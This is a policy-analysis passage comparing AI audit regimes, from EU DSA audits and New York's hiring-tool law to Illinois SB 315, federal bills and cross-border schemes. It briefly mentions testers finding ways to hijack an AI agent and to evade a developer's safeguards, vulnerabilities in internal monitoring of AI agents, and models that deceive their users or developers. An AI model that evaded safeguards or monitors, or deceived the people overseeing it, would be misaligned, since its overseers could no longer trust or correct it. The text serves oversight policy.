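Some repairs are well documented. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering fixes and others to stricter enforcement or further training of its filters. Anthropic said that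 one of the two institutes' discoveries, a general method of evading its safeguards, prompted it to restructure them rather than just fix that one flaw.

In all these cases the testers worked closely with the developer and found something that engineers could repair. The companies also chose which successes to publicise. If testers find that a model sometimes deceives its users, the problem is harder to fix, and the company may have no one clearly responsible for it.

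Outsiders are less able to judge the remaining risk when they learn of a flaw but not whether the developer has repaired it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. Published findings like this should come with a list of which flaws the developer has repaired and who checked the repairs.

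### Answering the auditor in public

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to respond to their auditors' recommendations. Each company hires an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor rates the company's compliance with each legal obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations where the rating is not fully positive. The company has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" describing what it will do, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the reports within three months of receiving the audit, according to IEU Monitoring.

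This duty now applies to an AI developer. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, its first audit report could take another year, so the public might not see it until early 2028. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, which concern the service in Europe, and need not examine unreleased models or the theft of model weights.

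The first 19 audits appeared at the end of 2024. In *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, Bertuzzi (2024) quoted a Commission official who considered the round largely a success and said many companies were already correcting themselves. Researchers who read the reports were much less impressed.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors avoided saying what the law required. The accounting firm EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. It mostly copied out the law and added Meta's own definitions. Under Facebook's definition, for instance, a user posts illegal content "frequently" only after seven infringements in a year. The Commission's rules encourage this because they direct auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. An auditor who doubts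 a benchmark that the company has met is supposed to conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors applied the same rules to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the service told minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure, and YouTube passed. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not establish whether its recommendation controls had worked throughout the year, and TikTok got a negative conclusion. The researchers saw only four public reports, not the confidential annexes, which may contain some of the missing evidence. But a company should not look worse because its auditor admitted uncertainty where another would have been vague. AI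 audits need a separate verdict of "not determined". That verdict should require the developer to supply the missing evidence, because otherwise developers would gain by withholding it.

Auditors also withheld opinions where the Commission was already investigating. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for this reason. The firms argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel replies that the law contains no such exemption, and that it allows sensitive material to be redacted only from the public version of a report. An auditor can state what its own evidence supports and add that the regulator may know more.

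FTI Consulting gave negative opinions on how X, formerly Twitter, assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the same duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, takes the episode as a sign that companies may already have captured the audit system. X broke no rule by switching, and regular rotation of auditors can protect their independence. A better rule would let a regulator block a change of auditor after a negative opinion, or at least require the new auditor to report on every open finding.

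KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, reports in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. This drop may not reflect better compliance. The shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100% in both years, so the figures seem to exclude obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. X's move from FTI to BDO would therefore have reduced the share of negative opinions even if X had changed nothing. Four platforms also joined in the second round, so the two figures cover different groups of platforms.

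The third round is still coming out in December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that Pornhub again declined to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year. The duty to answer has made the dispute public, and the Belfer researchers could not find even that much for most AI findings. But the dispute remains unsettled, and settling it would take someone with power over the company.

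### Deadlines, re-tests and reports to the regulator

Deadlines should depend on how dangerous the problem is. The developer might have 24 hours to cut off the 12 unfiltered accounts and a month to explain how it will control exemptions in future. Critics can fairly say that deadlines encourage superficial repairs, and that nobody can fix a deceptive model in a month. The short deadline should therefore apply only to containing the danger, for example by withdrawing a feature. The developer should propose a date for the full repair, and the auditor should comment publicly on that date.

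A re-test shows whether the repair worked. The auditor needs new attacks, because a developer can easily block the exact requests that succeeded last time. Confirming a modest improvement takes many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a failure rate from 2% to 1%, the auditor would need about 2,300 independent requests before the repair and as many after it. An auditor who recommended the repair has a reason to find that it worked, so a second team should re-test the most serious findings. Re-tests also take up the time of scarce specialists, but automated tests can handle most of the other findings.

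The auditor could have a duty to tell the regulator about a severe finding that the developer leaves unresolved. American securities law has a similar rule. When an auditor tells the board of a listed company that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must. In AI, such a duty could make staff less candid and developers less willing to invite auditors in. METR has admitted that worry about discouraging invitations influenced how it drafted one report. This problem is serious while audits are voluntary, but it would shrink if the law required audits and limited the duty to dangers that the board had failed to contain in time.

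### Delaying or withdrawing a model

A regulator with the power to stop a release can make a developer act on a finding at once. The main difficulty is that the tests are unreliable and dangerous models may be rare. If five of every 100 releases were dangerous, and a test caught 90% of those but also flagged 10% of the safe ones, it would flag about 14 releases, of which nine or ten would be safe. A long ban on each would be costly, and hospitals that already relied on a withdrawn model could be harmed.

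A short delay may still be worth it if the danger is a biological weapon. The regulator could pause the release for two weeks, order a second test with a different method, and extend the pause only if that test gave the same result. It could also start with a narrower order, such as closing the 12 accounts in the example, which would remove the danger without affecting the public chatbot. None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights, so a model with downloadable weights has to be audited before release.

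### Insurance and liability

An insurer can make repairs a condition of cover or charge more until the developer completes them. If a policy covers $100 million and a repair cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected loss falls by $1 million a year, and it can offer part of that as a discount. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' questions about excluding AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. An attack that does $100 billion of damage costs it the same $100 million as a far smaller one, so it has little reason to pay for preventing the worst cases.

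Liability could cover some of the loss above that limit. If one of the 12 customers misused the unfiltered model after the board had read the report, the victims could argue that the developer knew of the danger and did nothing. This gives developers a strong reason to act on findings, but also a reason to avoid receiving them. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to commission narrow audits or to ask auditors to report problems by telephone rather than in writing. Compulsory audits with a fixed minimum scope would prevent much of this avoidance, and courts could treat deliberately failing to look for problems as harshly as failing to act on them. Damages would still come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and few companies could pay for the harm it caused.

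Auditors who miss an obvious danger may also have to pay damages. Courts have long disagreed about who may sue them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable to a lender for mere negligence, though the lender had relied on their work, because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The breast implant scandal produced conflicting rulings in Europe. German courts rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while a French appeal court found the same certifier negligent in 2021 in a case other women had brought.

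Heavy liability can make auditors timid. Albert suspects that fear of being sued, more than a lack of evidence, explains why DSA auditors withheld opinions on matters under investigation. Heavy liability could also drive out small non-profits, leaving the work to large firms with good lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours that would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. A cap on damages for honest mistakes would also help.

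The liability cap should not protect an auditor who knowingly signs a false report. To deter false reports, the penalty may have to be several times the value of the business an auditor could lose by reporting honestly, and few auditors could pay that themselves. Insurance could cover penalties for negligence, but if it also covered deliberate falsehoods, the insurer would pay the penalty meant to keep the auditor honest.

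## Writing the duty to be audited into law

Until a legislature acts, a developer can turn down an audit, pick a lenient auditor or end the work halfway. A statute can remove these options, but its drafters have to settle seven matters:

- Who must have an audit. A revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, and a computing threshold misses a dangerous model that somebody trained cheaply.
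- How often, and by what date the auditor must finish.
- What the auditor checks the developer against, such as the statute, the developer's own safety framework or some limit on acceptable risk.
- Who may audit, who chooses the auditor and who pays.
- What the auditor may see, and whether that includes staff and running systems as well as documents.
- What the public and the regulator receive, and who decides on redactions.
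- What happens to a developer that refuses access or ignores the findings, and to an auditor who does poor work.

### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

Local Law 144, New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, is the best available test of compulsory AI auditing. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers screen candidates with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool advances 40% of men and 20% of women, the auditor divides 20 by 40 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.5 for women.

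For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but nobody can say how many of those employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or lets it override human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, and outsiders can't see which tools they use.

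In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

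The law's drafting explains much of this. The city keeps no register of covered employers, so it depends on complaints from rejected applicants, who rarely know that software scored them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.5. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and an employer with a poor result might reasonably fear that publishing it would invite a discrimination lawsuit costing far more.

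Identifying who is covered should be easier under frontier AI laws, because there are only about ten leading developers and a missing audit report would be obvious. The other faults could easily recur, since a frontier law can also lack a pass mark and its regulator can also lack the staff to judge the quality of an audit.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later.

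The duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that crosses these thresholds later has 90 days to comply. A developer that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold very little would be exempt, no matter how dangerous its model was.

Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new model before or at release, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models in-house. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The act defines catastrophic risk as a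 risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Because of this ban, if the chatbot's developer claims that its safeguard blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor has a legal basis for checking whether that is true, as well as whether staff followed the framework.

The act does not set the limits that a framework must contain. A developer could adopt a lax threshold for dangerous biological abilities, comply with it and still receive a good report. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer met them.

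An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor needs no licence, and no official approves the choice of auditor. A consultancy that had once hired a contractor with this expertise could plausibly qualify, even if nobody on the audit team had tested a biological weapons filter.

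The developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover Accenture's position as a large customer of Anthropic, or the free tokens that METR receives. The act also has no cooling-off period for staff and no rule on rotation. However, the auditor must describe in its report how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have.

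The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention interviews or access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that "materials" include a model, since the list in the act is not exhaustive, but it would have to make that argument to the developer, which is its client.

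The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the method and the information reviewed, name the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

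The redactions are a serious weakness. The developer makes them and sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If these officials ask for more, the act still allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the officials from freedom of information requests. This suggests that they were meant to receive such reports, but no clause requires the developer to provide them. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits. If the chatbot's auditor found 12 customers with an unfiltered version, the officials who would have to act might see only that the developer had removed a paragraph for security reasons.

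A developer that fails to get the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for one with revenue of $50 billion it is 0.002%. The damage to a company's reputation from being sued by the attorney general would probably matter more. A careless auditor faces no penalty.

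The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, and has 30 days to publish after receiving the report. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 for six months of work might publish nothing until July 2029, three years after the governor signed the act. A short amendment could add a deadline.

### Auditing standards that do not exist yet

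Illinois requires AI auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules don't help an auditor decide, for example, how many dangerous requests to send a chatbot when testing it. No equivalent rules exist for frontier AI, and the Illinois General Assembly did not tell any agency to write them.

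The most sensible reading is that the auditor must follow the general discipline of assurance work, as required by ISAE 3000 and by the similar standards American accountants use when they examine an organisation's compliance with a law. "Best practices" could then include rules made for AI evaluators, such as AEF-1. This reading would let a court penalise a developer whose auditor kept no records or never looked at the evidence, but it would not help the court decide whether an auditor should have sent 200 test requests or 2,000.

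The phrase also does not specify a level of assurance, so an auditor who gave only limited assurance could still claim to have followed accepted standards. Illinois could reduce these problems without waiting for better science by requiring auditors to name the standards they used and the level of assurance they reached.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same problem with a blueprint for federal rules, objecting that its most important requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not exist yet. Legislators can reply that a legal duty gives people a reason to develop the methods, but this is more plausible for record-keeping than for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer.

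### What California and New York require

Neither California nor New York requires an audit. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted, mentions outside assessors in two places. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could comply with the second requirement by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

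In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new profession time to grow, but the enacted version does not require them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, the state would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right, since a false statement about a safeguard is hard to detect from published documents. SB 813, the state's later law on verification organisations, did not restore the audit duty.

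The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same two clauses, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the use of third parties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the law's obligations and gives July 2027 as its starting date, but the amended text supports neither statement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) correctly states that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in the other two states.

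New York's new oversight office can write rules, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use this power to make developers publish what outside evaluators saw and who paid them. Because the power concerns disclosure, a developer would have a good case for challenging a rule that required a full audit.

### The European Union's exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the act, and its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for severe risks, in addition to their own testing.

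The code has two exceptions. A signatory needs no outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered poor access or little time. The first depends heavily on the developer's own comparison of the two models, which could be wrong when an outsider would be most useful, such as when a model has gained an ability that nobody thought to test. The code also doesn't require the outsider to judge whether the company as a whole meets a standard, only to evaluate the model.

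The EU's penalties are much larger than those in Illinois. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, even if the developer claims to have found no evaluator.

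High-risk systems have separate rules, which require an outside assessor only in some cases. An AI system inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment, often by a notified body. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose providers must use a notified body if they have not fully applied the official European standards or if no such standards exist. A hiring tool that needs an outside bias audit in New York City can therefore be sold in Europe with only its provider's own assessment.

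An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The accord is "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but has no legal force.

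The design requires four layers of oversight at each company: technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. It resembles corporate finance, where internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee each have a chance to catch what the others missed. The four layers of AI oversight add less protection than they seem to if they all depend on the same internal reports.

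The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan lists. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

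On 6 December the companies still had more than three weeks to hire an auditor. Even in January it will be hard to tell whether they met the deadline, because the accord does not define an external auditor. A company might count evaluators who already work there on a narrow question, as OpenAI has done with its pilots. The accord also sets no date for finishing the work, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, keep its promise and receive no findings for a year.

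The accord also doesn't specify what the auditor should check, what it may see, who receives the report or what happens after a bad one. Desai, who criticised the accord for not covering auditors' qualifications and independence, heads a firm that sells such audits, but anyone can confirm the omission by comparing the accord with the Illinois act. By the end of the year, the companies could fill in some of the missing detail themselves by publishing their auditors' names, terms of engagement and audit completion dates.

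### Federal proposals

The U.S. Congress has not passed an audit requirement, but its bills contain some of the most detailed audit provisions so far. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to retain a federally licensed verification organisation, which would report every six months. These organisations would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any material limit on that access.

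Besides checking compliance, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This closes the loophole of the lax framework, but nobody knows how to make that judgement reliably. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and might help someone carry out an attack that killed 100,000 people. If the chance of that attack is 0.1%, the expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion at $10 million per life, and the model passes. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance of such an attack from a 1% chance.

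The draft deals better with what happens after the audit. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. The developer would then have seven days to say how it would respond and attach the verifier's signed opinion on whether that response was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a violation would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

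Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would cover gross carelessness as well as honest mistakes. Verifiers could still lose their licences, but that might not worry a firm about to leave the market. The provisions on verification would expire after three years, which might discourage firms from training specialists.

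In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It divides developers into two groups and would require those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Much of this wording matches the Illinois act, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems, and fines would accrue daily. A developer that refused an audit for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

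Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months. Because a developer must meet both tests in a group, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but had no revenue would have neither duty.

Several details improve on the June draft. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin a year after the government had licensed the first one with capacity to take on work, so developers would not face a requirement they could not meet. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to negotiate over the findings before the government saw them. Verifiers would also have a strong reason to report problems in writing, because a verifier whose client's model proved unsafe could keep its licence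 if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on third-party auditing, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The newsletter Transformer reported in December that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Developers will be able to satisfy Illinois's act by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires.

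Two other proposals rely more on the state. According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Illinois act and both House texts let developers pick their own examiners. Anthropic's proposal keeps private evaluators but addresses this problem with a system for rating and assigning them.

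### The texts compared

A drafter could write a better law than any of these texts by combining the FRONTIER Act's provisions for access to staff and systems and for simultaneous delivery of reports, the Illinois deadline for publication, and European-style fines based on turnover. The law would still need three clauses that the American texts lack: a date by which the first audit must be finished, an outside body that assigns the auditor, and a spending threshold that applies whether or not the developer has revenue.

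| Text | Who is covered | How often | Against what | By whom | Access | Who sees the result | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since 2023 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Yearly | Bias calculations with no pass mark | Independent auditor, with no official assignment | Not specified | Public summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Yearly, with no completion date | One section of the act, including the developer's own framework | Competent third party that the developer picks | Necessary materials, unredacted | Public summary and redacted report; officials get the redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
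| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as Illinois | No audit | None | None | None | Public account of how far outside evaluators were involved | Up to $1 million; in New York $3 million for repeats |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | For each model, with two exceptions | Tests for severe risks | Qualified independent evaluators | "Appropriate" | European Commission; public summaries where necessary | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
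| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Every six months | The act, the framework and acceptable risk | Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Federal government | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, annual audit | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over three years | Yearly | The developer's own framework | Competent third party that the developer picks | Records, staff and systems | Public summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
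| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, licensed verification | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years | At least every six months | Acceptable risk | Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Federal government and developer simultaneously | Verifier can lose its licence |

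## Recognising audits across borders

A company can train a chatbot in California and release it in Brussels, Nairobi and Seoul on the same day. Illinois will soon require the developer to hire an auditor, the EU's code of practice calls for outside testing, and Kenya's government might want to know whether the chatbot's safeguard against biological weapons works in Kiswahili. Each government can repeat the audit, rely on someone else's or go without. If they all repeated it, they would compete for the same few qualified auditors, and the developer would have to open its records to each team in turn. Most governments have no AI institute, so for now they mostly go without.

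### How much of another country's work to accept

The least demanding form of cooperation is to share methods. Two governments agree on how to send test requests and score the answers. Each then does its own testing, so it has to trust the method but not the other government.

In joint testing, governments share the work of a single test. Singapore might run the model while Japan grades its Japanese-language answers, so each has to trust that the other did its part as described.

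Accepting another government's test results requires trust. If British testers report that a chatbot's filter stopped 98% of dangerous requests, a Canadian regulator that accepts this figure still decides for itself whether 98% is good enough. But it must trust the testers' skill and honesty, and check that they tested the version Canadians use.

Canada could also accept Britain's final decision and allow the chatbot to be sold because Britain had approved it. Canada would then depend on Britain's pass mark too, and on Britain's willingness to withdraw approval if something went wrong.

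*Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that 13 of 20 medicines regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean either recognised another regulator's approval directly or shortened their own review because of it. They relied most on the European, American and Canadian agencies. According to the study, this can spread approvals of products with unknown benefit unless the original decision rests on good evidence, the relying country adapts it to local circumstances, and its own staff can respond when contrary evidence appears. *Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation* notes in its survey of Asia-Pacific economies that a regulator that relies on another remains accountable for what it allows at home.

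### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets one audit of a manufacturer serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016, and the programme has since grown to cover around 7,000 manufacturers.

The five regulators first decide together which private organisations may audit. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), they assess each organisation every year over a four-year cycle. Officials visit its head office and watch its auditors at work in a factory, but may not help or coach them. They judge only the auditor, not the factory. Their approval counts in all five countries, so an auditor has to know all five sets of rules.

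A manufacturer then picks an approved organisation and pays it. The auditors read the manufacturer's documents to see whether it is ready, and visit to check whether its quality system works in practice. They assess the system against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, and against the extra rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. They grade every failure from 1 to 5, write the report on a standard template and share the results with the regulators. A smaller audit follows in each of the next two years, and a full one in the third.

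Each regulator decides how to use the report. Canada will not license most devices without MDSAP certification. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Japan may skip its site visit or ask for more documents. If a manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection, Brazil won't use reports on it until it passes another inspection. Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the TGA, usually does not repeat the audit but reserves the right to, according to its page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

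This is a good model for AI because the regulators share evidence but still make their own decisions. An auditor could test the biological weapons safeguard once, against a common core of requirements and a short list of additions for Illinois, the EU and South Korea. Each regulator could then apply its own pass mark.

The programme should not be copied in full. Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors and know when routine audits are coming, so the programme shares some of the conditions that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. Joint supervision by five regulators makes lenient auditing riskier, but auditors still have a motive to be lenient.

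A single audit can also keep products out of a country. In 2019 Canada made MDSAP the only route to its market for all but the lowest-risk devices. Kokavec, Meisami and Rotenberg (2026) report in *Barrier to Entry* that makers of an implant that treats sleep apnoea by stimulating a nerve in the tongue have stayed out. They put the usual cost of certification at $35,000 to $80,000 a year, too much for a small company in a small market. Their evidence on motives comes from the manufacturers, who may have other reasons for skipping a country. They want Canada to accept approvals from other trusted regulators as an alternative, as Australia does. A frontier developer could easily afford such a fee, but it might well skip a small country that demanded months of its engineers' time.

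### Security certificates and the cap on recognition

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement does a similar job for the security of products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. It had 36 participating countries by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

The maker of a firewall first writes down exactly what the product should protect against. A licensed laboratory tests those claims under the supervision of a national certification body, which issues a certificate that the other participating countries recognise. Only some of these countries may issue certificates, while the rest only accept them. Before a country becomes an issuer, experts from other members examine its certification body.

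Certificates come in seven levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means the laboratory verified the claims more extensively, but Common Criteria India stresses that it does not necessarily mean better security. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues work the same way.

Participants do not have to recognise the higher levels. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, explains that the current arrangement, ratified in 2014, covers certificates up to EAL 2. It also covers products evaluated strictly against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that an international group of experts has agreed for one type of product. The previous arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4.

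The cap makes sense because deeper evaluations depend more on judgement. At the higher levels, a laboratory studies the product's design and source code and looks for weaknesses nobody has listed, so two good laboratories may find different things. A foreign government can't easily tell whether the search was thorough. Some European countries, which know one another's laboratories better, agreed to recognise higher levels among themselves.

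AI regulators could copy this arrangement. Many countries might recognise an AAL-1 test of a chatbot's filter if the auditor had followed an agreed method. An AAL-2 conclusion about whether staff follow their procedures rests on interviews and samples that foreign officials never see, so at first only governments that had watched the auditor at work might recognise it.

Two features of the Common Criteria would transfer badly to AI audits. Certificates stay on the official list for five years, whereas a chatbot's developer may change it every week. Evaluations also cover only one product at a time. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its National Cyber Security Centre thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less important relative to good design and quick responses to threats, and because few British developers or buyers wanted certificates. Britain still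 accepts certificates that other countries issue.

Accreditors have their own agreements, under which members check one another's work and then treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A laboratory accredited in Japan can therefore send its test report to a buyer in Germany without a German accreditation. These agreements do not bind governments. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets a body from outside the EU do the work of a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with that body's country.

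### The network of government institutes

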